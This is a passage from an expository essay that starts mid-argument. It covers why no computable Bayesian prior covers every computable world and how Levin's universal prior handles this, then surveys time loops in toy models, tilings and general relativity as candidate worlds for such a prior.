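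1. Compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the first bit. If it is above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Show the predictor the string written so far, compute the probability that it gives to a 1 next, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the rest of the procedure is explicit. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per step, while a predictor that runs the procedure has zero loss.

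We can apply this construction to the physicists' rule. Before any data, the rule assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so we write 1. It now assigns probability 2/3 to another 1, so we write 0. With one 1 in two observations, the probability is back to 1/2, and we write 1 again. The resulting sequence, 101010…, defeats the rule even though its pattern is obvious. A cleverer predictor would recognize the pattern, but the same construction would produce a subtler sequence that defeats that predictor.

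For Yudkowsky's exercise, this means that every Bayesian reasoner a programmer could build leaves out some computable world. That world has a simple program, made up of the reasoner's own program and a few instructions for producing the opposite of whatever bit the reasoner expects next. The probability the reasoner gives to the sequence so far at least halves with every bit, so its prior for the complete sequence is zero.

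Putnam thought scientists had a better method. They consider hypotheses in the order people propose them, and use the first that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that this only shifts the problem to the supply of hypotheses, because no program can supply all the computable ones. If scientists may use an outside source that does, a Bayesian may use it too, and will learn just as well. The objection seems right, and it shows that the difficulty is in listing the hypotheses, not in how a reasoner uses the list.

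### Why Levin widened the list

Putnam's argument implies that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. If one could, a second program could average them with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which would make it a computable predictor that detects every computable pattern. Going through all programs and keeping only those that compute probability measures does not work either. A program may stop giving answers at some point, as in the halting problem, and no algorithm can determine which programs to keep, according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

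Levin's solution was to keep the bad programs on the list. Sterkenburg uses functions of whole numbers to explain why this helps. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that have a value for every number. We could then define a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth listed function's value at n. The new function would be computable and have a value for every number, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every function there. Now let the list also include programs that run forever on some inputs. If the nth program never gives an answer for n, neither does the new function, so the two need not differ and the contradiction disappears. Listing all programs, good and bad, is easy because they are finite strings.

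For probabilities, the wider class consists of semicomputable semimeasures. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 may add up to less than the probability of x. The toy machine defines one. A quarter of all tapes begin with 11 and print nothing, so the probabilities of a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 add up to only 3/4. A semimeasure is semicomputable if a program can compute estimates of each of its values that never fall and that converge to the value. For the universal prior, the estimating program runs all programs in parallel and adds each one's weight to its estimate of M(x) once that program has printed x. The estimate gets as close as we like to M(x), but we never know how close it is, because another program may still print x later.

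The universal prior is the weighted average of all semicomputable semimeasures. It is itself a semicomputable semimeasure, and it dominates all the others, including every computable measure. The class of computable measures has no member that dominates all the others.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways to interpret the missing probability, as the chance that the observations end or as a defect in the predictor. Sterkenburg finds the first hard to reconcile with the claim that a string of bits can represent any learning problem, because if that claim is true, the string could also represent the end of the observations.

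### Why the universal prior is still uncomputable

To predict the next bit, a reasoner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x), which gives the predicted probability of a 1. We can approximate both numbers from below, but as the estimates rise, their ratio may go up or down.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach these predictions from below. Suppose that one could. We write 1s until the program shows that the predicted probability of another 1 is above one half, and then we write a 0. The program must eventually show this, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the universal prior learns every computable sequence. Repeating these steps forever produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the universal prior gives a 1 a probability above one half. The universal prior would therefore fail to learn this sequence, which contradicts the fact that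 it learns every computable one.

The remaining option is a program whose estimates of each prediction eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. A reasoner that has to act must stop and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole reasoner is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the general result that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the universal prior.

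Sterkenburg asks what we gain from Levin's wider class if its predictions are uncomputable anyway. A plain average over the computable measures is also uncomputable, but it is just as reliable in computable worlds and has no missing probability. The criticism is fair for an ideal reasoner that need not be a program. A reasoner that somebody has to build can't use either prior, so its programmer has to decide which computable worlds to leave out.

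### Does the list contain every conceivable world?

Even an ideal reasoner's list of possible worlds may be too short. The list includes any world that a Turing machine can compute, whether causal or logical. If Yudkowsky is right that discrete worlds with self-consistent Time-Turners are computable, it includes those too.

Rathmanner and Hutter go much further, claiming that by the Church–Turing thesis, the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". In their view, our world follows precise, though not necessarily deterministic, rules, and every known physical system is computable. Hutter adds that discovering an uncomputable physical system would overturn the thesis. But the thesis covers only procedures, so Hutter's argument depends on the stronger, physical thesis that nature itself is computable.

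The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature was not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg similarly regards a limit on which hypotheses could be true as a metaphysical assumption about the world, and argues that assuming computability needs justification like any other such assumption.

The success of computable physics is a good reason to give computable worlds most of the prior probability, but not a reason to give them all of it. It also doesn't show which worlds are conceivable. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that one could add all the uncomputable environments to the list without changing any prediction, because the universal prior would give each a weight of zero. Zero weight does no harm if the aim is to predict about as well as every computable predictor. But the list in Yudkowsky's exercise has to include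 worlds with hypercomputers, such as a world with a halting oracle, which can be described in one sentence even though no program can print the oracle's answers.

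## Describing a world with stable time loops

The universal prior covers a world with time loops if and only if a program can compute that world. A program can compute time travel that rewrites the past by restoring a saved state, adding the traveller and continuing from there.

If the rewriting eventually stops changing anything, the result is a stable loop. Suppose someone always leaves at 9 with a card marked 0 or 1, and the people who receive the card at 8 choose the digit for the card that leaves. If they copy the digit, the second restoration produces exactly the same state as the first. Further restorations would change nothing, so the program can stop restoring and let the world run past 9. In this final version of the evening, the card that arrives has the same digit as the card that leaves. If they always write the opposite digit, the program restores 8 p.m. with a 0, then a 1,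 then a 0 and so on, and the world never reaches 10 p.m.

Rewriting can also miss a consistent evening. Suppose the card can show 0, 1 or 2, and people answer 0 with 1, 1 with 0, and 2 with 2. A program that starts with 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although an evening with a 2 would be consistent. To be sure of finding a stable loop, a program has to consider every possible card.

### Why a loop has no order of computation

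In a causal world, we can start with the probability of each state at 7 p.m., multiply by the probability of each state at 8 given the state at 7, and then do the same for 9 given 8. This gives a probability for every possible evening. With a Time-Turner, the laws give the probability of the state at 9 given the state at 8, and of the state at 8 given the state at 9, so neither hour's probabilities can be calculated first. According to *Causal Universes*, multiplying these two sets of conditional probabilities would yield nonsense.

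The cards show what kind of nonsense. Under the copying rule, the digit at 9 must equal the digit at 8, and because the card travels back, the digit at 8 must equal the digit at 9. The product of the two probabilities is 1 for an evening with two 0s, 1 for an evening with two 1s, and 0 for the two mixed evenings. Probabilities should add up to 1, but these products add up to 2. Under the opposite rule, all four products are 0. The total in each case is the number of consistent histories, which depends on the rule:

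| Rule | Digit that leaves if 0 arrives | Digit that leaves if 1 arrives | Consistent histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 | Two |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | None |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 | One |
| Set to 1 | 1 | 1 | One |

*Simple time loops*, a diagram in Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), shows the first two rules as electrical circuits whose output travels back in time to become their input. An amplifier gives a consistent loop, and an inverter gives a paradoxical one. Moravec listed several things the inverter's signal might do, such as hover between 0 and 1. This works if the signal can take any value x in that range, because the inverter turns x into 1 − x and so leaves 1/2 unchanged. More generally, every continuous rule that maps the range from 0 to 1 into itself leaves at least one value unchanged.

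Moravec also suggested that the circuit's components might mysteriously fail. In a world with stable loops, consistency would explain such a failure. If no consistent history contains a working inverter loop, then in every consistent history either something prevents the loop from working or nobody builds it. A flip therefore rules out the histories in which it happens, and it rules out the whole world only if the laws make the flip unavoidable.

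### A time loop in the Game of Life

Yudkowsky's example uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A cell with three live neighbours will be alive, a cell with two will keep its current state, and a cell with any other number will be dead.

Yudkowsky took a 4-by-4 grid that exists for three ticks and changed one rule. On the second tick, the cell in the second row and second column takes its state from its own state on the third tick instead of from its neighbours on the first. Each tick takes 16 bits to describe, so a complete history takes 48 bits, and there are 2⁴⁸, or 281,474,976,710,656, candidate histories. A program can check them all and keep only those that obey every rule. Yudkowsky considered this practical for a cluster of ordinary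 processors.

Suppose that on the first tick three cells in a row are alive, with the looped cell in the middle. Under Conway's rules, they become a column of three on the second tick and a row again on the third. This history also obeys the changed rule, because the looped cell is alive on both the second and third ticks. In another history with the same start, the looped cell is dead on the second tick, so only the cells above and below it are alive. Those two cells have no live neighbours and die, while the looped cell has two and stays dead. The grid is empty on the third tick, so the looped cell again has the same state on both ticks, as the changed rule requires.

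Yudkowsky's starting grid also allowed two histories. Each local rule is deterministic, but together they don't determine which history occurs, and nothing within that world explains why the looped cell is dead in one and alive in the other.

A much smaller search is enough, because everything on the second tick except the looped cell follows from the first tick by the usual rules. A program can take each starting grid, guess the looped cell's state, and run forward to check the guess. With 65,536 starting grids and two guesses for each, it has only 131,072 candidates to check. A commenter on the essay suggested carrying the unknown state through the calculation as a symbol. For the row of three, calling it x gives the equation x = x, which both values satisfy.

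The looped cell follows the "set to 1" rule if it has three live neighbours on the second tick, the "copy" rule if it has two, and the "set to 0" rule otherwise. It never follows the flip rule, so every starting grid has either one history or two.

### How often a loop has a consistent history

Other laws may allow no consistent history. Suppose n different things could arrive from the future, and a rule determines what goes back in time for each possible arrival. A consistent history needs a fixed point, which is an arrival that makes the same thing go back. If we choose the rule at random, each possible arrival has a 1/n chance of being a fixed point, so the expected number of fixed points is n × 1/n = 1, however large n is.

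The actual number varies a good deal. Berghammer, Desharnais and Winter (2025), in *Counting Specific Classes of Relations Regarding Fixed Points and Reflexive Points*, proved that of the nⁿ possible rules, the number with exactly k fixed points is

C(n, k) × (n − 1)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For n = 2, this gives one rule with no fixed point, two rules with one and one rule with two, as in the table. The share of rules with no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 25% for n = 2 and about 35% for n = 10, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. For large n, another 37% of rules have exactly one fixed point, and the remaining 26% have more than one.

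The chance that every loop has a fixed point falls as loops are added. For ten separate loops with large n and independent random rules, it is only about 1%. A commenter on *Causal Universes* who had thought about similar constraints on grid worlds concluded that the constraints are too likely to exclude every history unless some states can have more than one successor.

Nature's laws are not random rules, however, and physicists often solve circular problems. Another commenter mentioned charged particles, whose motion depends on electromagnetic fields that in turn depend on the particles. Such problems usually have exactly one solution. The 1/e figure applies to arbitrary rules, so it is weak evidence about how often physically realistic loops would be consistent.

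### A short program that still has to choose

If the number of candidate histories is finite, a program can find a consistent one or show that none exists. It lists the candidates in a fixed order, tests each one against the laws, and prints the first that passes. The instructions for listing and testing are short and work for any such world, so the program is only slightly longer than a description of the laws. The search may take extremely long, which doesn't affect the program's weight under the universal prior but would reduce it under a prior that penalized slow programs.

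Printing the first consistent history requires an ordering that is not part of the laws. Suppose the program starts from a given Life grid, writes 0 for dead and 1 for alive, and lists the candidates in numerical order. The looped cell will then be dead whenever both states are consistent. If the program lists them in reverse, the cell will be alive in those cases. Another program could choose at random, or contain an extra bit that specifies the choice. These programs are different hypotheses because they predict different observations. To give likelihoods, a description of a loop world must include a rule for choosing among its histories or dividing probability among them.

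In the Life world, seventeen bits can specify any consistent history, with sixteen for the starting grid and one for the loop. In a world with a million independent copy loops, specifying the history could take a million bits, and a short rule such as "always 0" would have a far higher prior than any particular irregular series of outcomes.

### Does the search only imitate a loop?

The first section described a reader's proposal to represent a time-loop world by a graph without cycles, in which a search selects a consistent history. Another commenter on *Causal Universes* objected that this confuses two accounts. In one, the future really affects the past, while in the other, some process generates many possible futures and discards those that break the rules of time travel. The inhabitants could not tell which account was true, but the commenter found the second much more complex, because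 a process able to discard futures for any reason would just happen to enforce the rules that real time travel would produce.

The second account is not much more complex when measured by program length, because it needs the same laws as the first plus instructions for listing and testing histories. If those instructions take 100 bits, they add at most 100 bits to the universal prior's total prediction loss over all time. The first account is not a program, so a reasoner whose hypotheses are all programs can't compare the two. A reasoner that considers both accounts could never use evidence to decide between them, because they give every observation the same probability.

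The objection therefore affects what the reasoner can believe, but not what it predicts. Yudkowsky wanted a list of the worlds we might be living in, and "the history satisfies these rules" describes a loop world more directly than "a program searches for a history that satisfies these rules".

Yudkowsky raised a related puzzle about a program that lists every string of a certain length and marks those that obey the laws of such a world. Some of the marked strings may describe people who remember travelling through time, and he did not know whether marking a string would make their experiences real. However, checking a string requires applying the laws to every cell of the history it describes, and for the parts without loops this is the same arithmetic as running the world forward.

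### Worlds that never end

An exhaustive search works only if there are finitely many candidates. If people keep building time machines forever, a choice that looks harmless at the first loop may lead to an unavoidable flip at the thousandth. Looking ahead any fixed distance may not be enough. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem using tiles.

The tiles are squares with coloured edges. Given a finite set of tile types, the task is to cover an infinite plane with unrotated copies so that touching edges have the same colour. We can think of the plane as spacetime, the matching rule as the laws of nature, and a complete tiling as a history. The laws are local, since each tile has to match only its four neighbours.

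*Tessellations* (2016) explains how tiles can record a computation. Each row represents a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and the tiles' colours force the next row to follow by the machine's rules. If the machine halts, no tile fits beneath the one that represents the halt. Once the starting tile is in place, we can therefore complete the tiling if and only if the machine never halts. So no program can decide, for every tile set and starting tile, whether any history is possible.

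*Medvedev logic is undecidable* (2026) states a stronger theorem, first proved by Robert Berger in the 1960s, that no program can decide whether any given set of tiles can cover the plane, even without a required starting tile. A program can discover that a tile set fails by finding a square too large for it to cover, but no program can recognize exactly the sets that succeed. A list of worlds described by consistency rules therefore has the same problem as a list of axiom systems, because some entries describe no world and no program can remove exactly those.

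### Histories that no program can compute

*Nonrecursive Tilings of the Plane. I* (Hanf, 1974) constructs a set of tiles that can cover the plane from a required starting tile, but only in patterns that no program can compute. The tiles record the steps of a machine that tests an endless sequence of 0s and 1s in the first row. One of several tests that would work assigns a digit of the sequence to each program and proceeds as follows.

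1. The machine runs every program in parallel, giving each its own text as input.
2. When a program prints 0 and halts, the machine checks that the program's digit is 1. When a program prints 1 and halts, the machine checks that its digit is 0.
3. If a digit is wrong, the machine halts, and the tiling cannot continue.

Some sequences pass this test forever. We get one by giving every program that prints 0 or 1 and halts the opposite of the digit it prints, and giving every other program a 0. But no program can compute a sequence that passes. If one could, it would take any program's text as input, print that program's digit and halt. Given its own text, it would have to print the opposite of what it prints, which is impossible. Every complete tiling therefore contains an uncomputable row.

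Myers (1974), in *Nonrecursive Tilings of the Plane. II*, removed the need for a starting tile. His tiles force a pattern of larger and larger squares, each containing part of a tiling like Hanf's. Signals along the diagonals make all the squares use the same sequence. A program that computed a tiling of the plane with these tiles could read off this sequence, so no such tiling is computable.

*Π⁰₁ Sets and Tilings* (Jeandel and Vanier, 2011) gives the general principle behind Hanf's construction. If a machine can always detect violations of a condition on infinite sequences in finite time, then there is a set of tiles and a starting tile whose tilings correspond to the sequences that satisfy the condition.

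These results are about tiles, and applying them to time loops is an inference. One way to apply them uses only the one-bit loops. Suppose a world's laws produce an endless series of short copy loops, each of which can yield a 0 or a 1, while a machine tests the digits as above. If the machine ever finds a wrong digit, the laws make it start a flip loop that cannot fail. No consistent history contains such a loop, so no digit can ever be wrong. This world has short laws and consistent histories, and each loop might last only a second, but none of those histories is computable. A program could compute a consistent history up to any chosen date, but it could not keep choosing digits forever without eventually causing a flip.

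### What a halting oracle adds

Myers notes that a halting oracle is always enough to find a tiling if one exists. The procedure places tiles one at a time, working outward from the centre. Before keeping a tile, it asks the oracle about a program that checks larger and larger squares around the pattern and halts if it finds one that no arrangement of tiles can complete. If the program would never halt, the pattern extends to squares of every size. A standard argument, also used in *Complex Tilings* by Durand, Levin and Shen, then shows that it extends to the whole plane. At least one tile always passes, so the procedure never gets stuck. The same method would work for the endless series of copy loops, with digits in place of tiles.

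Without an oracle, we can still approach a tiling by trial and error. Hanf observed that with n types of tile, a systematic procedure changes the tile at the kth position fewer than nᵏ times. Every tile eventually stops changing, but in general we can't tell when it has. We can approximate the universal prior's predictions in the same way.

Durand and colleagues show that for any tile set that covers the plane, and any yes-or-no problem that no program can solve, some tiling would not enable a program to solve the problem, even if the program could read the tiling. So no tile set can force all its histories to encode the answers to the halting problem, and an uncomputable world may contain no hypercomputer that can solve it.

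A world also counts as computable if a program can compute the probabilities of its histories, so perhaps coin tosses could produce these tilings. Levin points out in *Forbidden Information* that coin tosses do work for some tile sets with no computable tiling. If the tiles require only a highly irregular sequence, random digits can supply one.

Access to random bits does not help a program produce a sequence that passes the test described above. In *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) study negligible sets of sequences, meaning sets for which a program with random bits has zero probability of producing any member. The set of sequences that pass this test is one of their examples. The universal prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of all histories of the corresponding loop world, even though it gives positive probability to every finite opening stretch of those histories.

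## What physics says about time loops

The laws behind the loops in the last section were invented, but some solutions of general relativity, Einstein's well-tested theory of gravity, also contain loops. These loops are closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that always run toward the local future yet return to the event where they started.

### Light cones and Gödel's universe

When light flashes at an event, the events it reaches as it spreads form the surface of that event's future light cone. Nothing travels faster than light, so every journey from the event stays inside the cone. Where gravity is negligible, all the cones point the same way, and no journey can return to the event where it began. Mass tilts the cones near it, and rotating mass tilts them in the direction of rotation. If the cones all around a circle tilt far enough, a traveller can go around it, always moving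 into the local future, and arrive at the moment of departure.

The logician Kurt Gödel published the most famous example in 1949. His universe is infinite, does not expand, and contains a uniform fluid that rotates everywhere. Gavassino (2024), in *Life on a closed timelike curve*, writes the solution in a form where a short step around a circle of radius r has the squared length

(sinh² r − sinh⁴ r) × (angle of the step)²

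Here sinh r is (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. A positive squared length is a distance in space, zero is the path of a light ray, and a negative value means that a traveller could take the step moving slower than light. For small r the expression is close to r², as for an ordinary circle. It becomes negative when sinh r exceeds 1, which means r is greater than ln(1 + √2), or about 0.88. Every circle with a larger r is therefore a closed timelike curve. Since all places in this universe are alike, such curves pass through every event.

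The philosopher Alasdair Richmond explains in an essay for Inference (2018) that a time traveller in Gödel's universe would have to move at about 71% of the speed of light or more, and that the fuel would outweigh the rocket. Gödel thought this made the trip impractical. Our universe is not the one Gödel described, because it is expanding and does not appear to rotate.

### A wormhole time machine

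Gödel's loops have always existed. In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described how an advanced civilization might make one from a wormhole, a short tunnel between two places that may be far apart. *From wormhole to time machine* divides the work into acquiring a wormhole, creating a time difference between its two mouths, and bringing the mouths together. With convenient numbers, it might go like this:

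1. Mouths A and B start side by side, each with a clock that reads zero.
2. A stays at home while B travels at 80% of the speed of light, five years out and five years back by A's clock. At that speed B's clock runs at 60% of the normal rate, so it reads 6 years when B gets home and A's clock reads 10.
3. Through the tunnel, the two clocks always agree. Someone who enters B when its clock reads 6 comes out of A when A's clock reads 6, four years before going in.

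A loop forms once light could cross the distance between the mouths in less than the time difference, according to *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (2019). Here that happens on B's way home, when A's clock reads 6 years and 8 months, B's clock reads 4 years, and B is 2⅔ light-years away. A light signal that leaves A in year 4 reaches B at that moment and comes out of A just as it sets off. Nobody can use the machine to travel back before year 4. *Wormhole restrictions from quantum energy inequalities* (2024) likewise notes that such a machine can reach back only to its own creation.

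The hard part is getting the wormhole. It would collapse unless something with negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space, held it open. Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy, but apparently within strict limits. *Some Thoughts on Energy Conditions and Wormholes* reports a 1996 calculation by Ford and Roman, who found that the wormhole's throat could be no wider than a few thousand Planck lengths, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, unless the negative energy lay in an extremely thin band around it.

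### Novikov's self-consistency principle

In 1990 the Russian astrophysicist Igor Novikov and several colleagues, including Thorne, proposed that in a world with time loops, events that obey the laws of physics locally can happen only if they are part of a complete history that obeys those laws everywhere. A traveller may meet their younger self, but the meeting must happen as the younger self experienced it.

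A reader discussing the blog post *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* argued that general relativity rules out paradoxes because it describes a history by giving one state to each point of spacetime. In a paradox, a particle would have to both be and not be at the same place and time, which the theory has no way to describe. Another reader objected that a single stable history is a separate assumption. That is true, but general relativity makes that assumption. A theory that allows several states at one point, such as the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that travellers arrive in a different version of the world, describes another kind of world, which needs its own place on the list.

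The argument rules out contradictory histories, but it doesn't show that every starting point leads to a consistent one. If aiming a ball a certain way could lead only to contradictions, Novikov's principle would imply that nobody could ever aim it that way. A future time machine would then restrict what people can do long before anyone used it. Gödel considered a similar worry in an unpublished draft. He replied that the same conflict with free will arises in any world with strict causality, so his universe was no more absurd than such a world.

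### Billiard balls that hit themselves

Fernando Echeverria, Gunnar Klinkhammer and Thorne looked for such a starting point in *Billiard balls in wormhole spacetimes with closed timelike curves* (1991). The full paper is a chapter of Klinkhammer's thesis, *Multiply Connected Spacetimes and Closed Timelike Curves in Semiclassical Gravity* (1992). The three physicists imagined a perfectly elastic ball moving near a stationary wormhole at much less than the speed of light. The wormhole sends the ball back in time by a fixed amount without changing its speed. For each initial path, which the ball follows before it can meet its older self, they counted the histories that obey the laws of mechanics.

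They called a path dangerous if the ball, left alone, would enter the wormhole, come out earlier and hit its younger self. A hard hit would keep the younger ball out of the wormhole, which is a contradiction because no older ball could then come out to hit it. But the same path also allows gentler collisions. In one history, the older ball grazes the younger one on its left rear side. The younger ball speeds up a little, veers slightly right and still enters the wormhole. It then comes out on a slightly different line and delivers exactly that glancing blow. In another history, the blow lands on the front right side and slows the ball. The force of a collision can vary continuously, so it can take a value that makes the history consistent, much as the value 1/2 did for the inverter in the last section.

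Even a harmless path can have several histories. Suppose a wormhole's two mouths are 10 metres apart, and a ball that goes in comes out 5 seconds before it entered. A ball rolled through the gap between the mouths can simply cross it. Alternatively, an older copy of the ball may hit it from the side at 2 metres per second as it crosses the line between the mouths. The two exchange velocities, so the younger ball enters the wormhole at 2 metres per second, comes out of the other mouth 5 seconds earlier, and rolls back to the point of collision. It travels 10 metres outside the wormhole in 5 seconds, so it arrives just in time to be the older copy. The collision restores its original velocity, and it leaves on its original path. The two histories are identical long before and long after the crossing, and the laws and starting conditions don't determine which one happens.

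A ball can also pass through the wormhole many times between its two visits to the collision, going further back on each trip. For a wide range of initial paths, Klinkhammer and his co-authors found a consistent history for every number of trips, so each of these paths has infinitely many. The range included all the dangerous paths they could analyse for small balls and small, widely separated mouths. A ball at rest far from the wormhole has only one history, in which it stays there. The researchers found no path without a consistent history, though their search left out some dangerous ones. *Billiard in the space with a time machine* (2010) also found no contradictions in the system it studied, and found several possible histories for many starting conditions.

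*Quantum Mechanics and Closed Timelike Curves* (2007) objects that real balls can break. If we repeat a consistent collision with increasingly fragile balls, or with balls that contain a small explosive, one will eventually shatter, and its pieces will not follow the path that the collision requires. A fragile ball therefore can't have the same history as a sturdy one, but it may have another, such as rolling across the gap. To find a paradox, one would have to rule out every history, but nobody has proved that complicated objects always have a consistent one.

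### Free choice and fading memories

Tobar and Costa (2020), in *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, looked for time loops that leave people entirely free. In their model, people in separate regions of spacetime each receive a state, do whatever they like to it and send out the result. The laws outside the regions determine what each person receives, given what the others send. Tobar and Costa allow only laws that give exactly one consistent history, whatever the people do.

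This requirement is strict. With one person, what arrives can't depend on what that person sends, because they might decide to send the opposite of whatever they receive. With two people, messages can go in only one direction. If each received the bit that the other sent, one could send back the same bit they received while the other sent the opposite of theirs, and no history would be consistent.

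With three or more people, loops become possible. In one example, four people form a ring, and each receives a 1 only if the person before them sends a 1 and the other two send 0s. If all four flip what they receive, the only consistent history is that everyone receives a 0 and sends a 1. If all four pass on what they receive, everyone receives and sends a 0. Each person can signal to any other, depending on what the others do, which would be impossible if the four regions had an order in time.

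Loops are compatible with free choice as long as nobody can send a message to their own past. This condition excludes the copy and flip loops of the last section. Tobar and Costa leave open which real spacetimes, if any, would enforce laws that meet it.

A traveller who spent a whole lifetime on a time loop would also be unable to keep forming memories all the way around it. Forming memories requires entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, to increase. *Can we travel to the past?* (2019) points out that entropy can't keep increasing around a closed loop, because it has to return to its starting value.

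Gavassino derives a stronger result from quantum mechanics, for an isolated spaceship that circles the axis of a universe like Gödel's. One trip around the loop amounts to a rotation of 360 degrees, which in quantum mechanics returns every system to its original state, so everything aboard ends the loop in the state it started in. A particle that decays early in the trip forms again near the end, and the passengers' memories disappear. The history is consistent for any initial state, so there is no need to assume Novikov's principle separately.

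The proof needs a fixed spacetime with a rotational symmetry, and it doesn't cover someone who enters a wormhole from outside and leaves again. But a reasoner aboard this ship could never remember completing the loop and would have to infer it from the shape of spacetime.

### Chronology protection

Most of the doubt about loops concerns whether nature allows them to form. In *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992), Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. He proved that building a time machine within a limited region of an infinite space, with no influence from a singularity or from infinity, requires negative energy. Quantum theory allows some negative energy, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a machine. The theorem also doesn't apply to Gödel's universe, where nobody has to build the loops, or to rotating black holes, which contain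 singularities.

Hawking's other argument is that a buildup of energy would stop the first loop from closing. In the wormhole example, light can go from A to the approaching mouth B, through the tunnel and around again. Because B is moving toward the light at 80% of light speed, the light's frequency and energy triple on every lap. A pulse also becomes three times shorter, so its energy becomes nine times as concentrated unless the beam spreads out. A wormhole can spread the beam enough to keep ordinary light from building up, but quantum fluctuations of empty space are harder to stop. Hawking argued that their energy would grow without limit as the loop was about to close and would warp spacetime enough to prevent it. *Optical time travel* (2026), a proposal to test the idea with light in a laboratory, compares this growth to the amplified noise of a laser.

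Sung-Won Kim and Thorne had calculated a similar growth but expected quantum gravity to stop it soon enough. They estimated that the distortion of spacetime in a machine one metre across would be about one part in 10³⁵, too small to measure. Hawking replied that they had based the cutoff on a time that depends on the observer. He argued that if the cutoff were based on a distance that is the same for all observers, the distortion would be large enough to change the spacetime completely. It is hard to say who is right without an established theory of quantum gravity.

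Hawking added that no hordes of tourists from the future have invaded us. This is weak evidence that time travel is impossible, because his own analysis implies that nobody could travel back to before the first time machine existed, so the lack of tourists suggests only that nobody has built one yet.

Other physicists had found special quantum states whose energy stays finite as the first loop approaches. Kay, Radzikowski and Wald (1996) proved in *Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon* that if the loops arise within a limited region, their boundary always contains points where the energy of a quantum field is infinite or undefined, even in these states. In any neighbourhood of those points, however small, the field can't obey the rules it obeys in ordinary spacetime.

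The theorem covers simple fields, whose waves pass through one another, on a spacetime they do not affect. It therefore shows that a standard theory fails at the boundary, which could mean that loops cannot form or that we need a better theory there. Kay and colleagues read it as support for Hawking but declined to guess whether a full quantum theory of gravity would avoid the problem. They expect similar trouble in most spacetimes where a light ray can close on itself, though they mention a special case, suggested by Roger Penrose, in which the usual rules still work.

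Some designs don't need negative energy. Following a 2005 model by Amos Ori, *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (Xavier, 2026) describes a wave in empty space that turns ordinary closed circles into closed timelike curves. Hawking's theorem doesn't apply, because the boundary of the loops is not confined to a limited region in the way the theorem requires. But Xavier does not identify a source for the wave or show how the region would join onto ordinary space, and nobody knows whether it would be stable. *A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* (2026) traces the loops in Ori's model and several others to one step, joining the two ends of a coordinate that follows light rays. Xavier's solution includes the same step. These models show that Einstein's equations allow such loops, but are weaker evidence that a natural process could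 produce them.

Time loops deep inside rotating black holes may not survive either. *Quasi-bound States of Scalar field inside the Dyonic Kerr-Sen Black Hole* (2026) finds that fields in the loop region of one such black hole grow exponentially, and predicts that they will disrupt the region.

### What this means for a prior

Gödel's solution is a model of Einstein's equations in which closed timelike curves exist. Time loops therefore differ from the axioms in the first section, which have no models and so could not be satisfied by any world. Anyone who calls such curves incoherent must also call general relativity incoherent. Gödel's solution alone does not show that people or machines could interact with their own past, but the billiard balls and the ring of four people make that plausible, at least for simple systems.

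The arguments against loops rest on physical assumptions, for example about how much negative energy quantum theory allows and how gravity behaves at the smallest scales. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) points out that if chronology protection leaves any lasting trace in the laws of gravity, those laws must differ from general relativity, which has exact solutions with loops. Physicists have good reason to expect general relativity to fail somewhere, so Hawking may well be right. But a reasoner who gave loops a probability of zero would have to be certain of the theory that replaces general relativity.

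Different kinds of time loop also need separate entries on the list, because the evidence affects them differently. The expansion of our universe rules out Gödel's solution as a description of it but has no bearing on wormholes. A successful theory of quantum gravity might exclude wormhole time machines. Neither the expansion nor such a theory would count against a loop in a world with entirely different laws, such as the altered Game of Life.

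## How a time-loop hypothesis makes predictions

A time-loop hypothesis can't predict anything without a rule for how probable each consistent history is. The laws of mechanics for billiard balls near a wormhole don't provide this rule, and neither does the exhaustive search in *Causal Universes*. Three possible rules differ so much that each needs its own place on the list of worlds.

### Equal weights, stationary distributions and postselection

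Equal weighting gives every consistent history the same probability. In the altered Game of Life, a row of three live cells allows two histories, so the looped cell is alive on the second tick with probability 1/2. If we apply the rule to all starting grids together, a grid that allows two histories becomes twice as probable as a grid that allows one. A loop on the second tick then changes the probabilities on the first. The probabilities also depend on how finely we describe the histories, because a detail that could go either way splits one history into two and doubles its weight. The rule gives no answer for a billiard ball with infinitely many consistent histories, because they can't all have the same positive probability.

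Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, asked for consistent probabilities instead of a consistent history. Let T(x → y) be the chance that y goes back in time if x arrives from the future. For ordinary, non-quantum messages, Deutsch's condition is that

p(y) = the sum of p(x) × T(x → y) over all x

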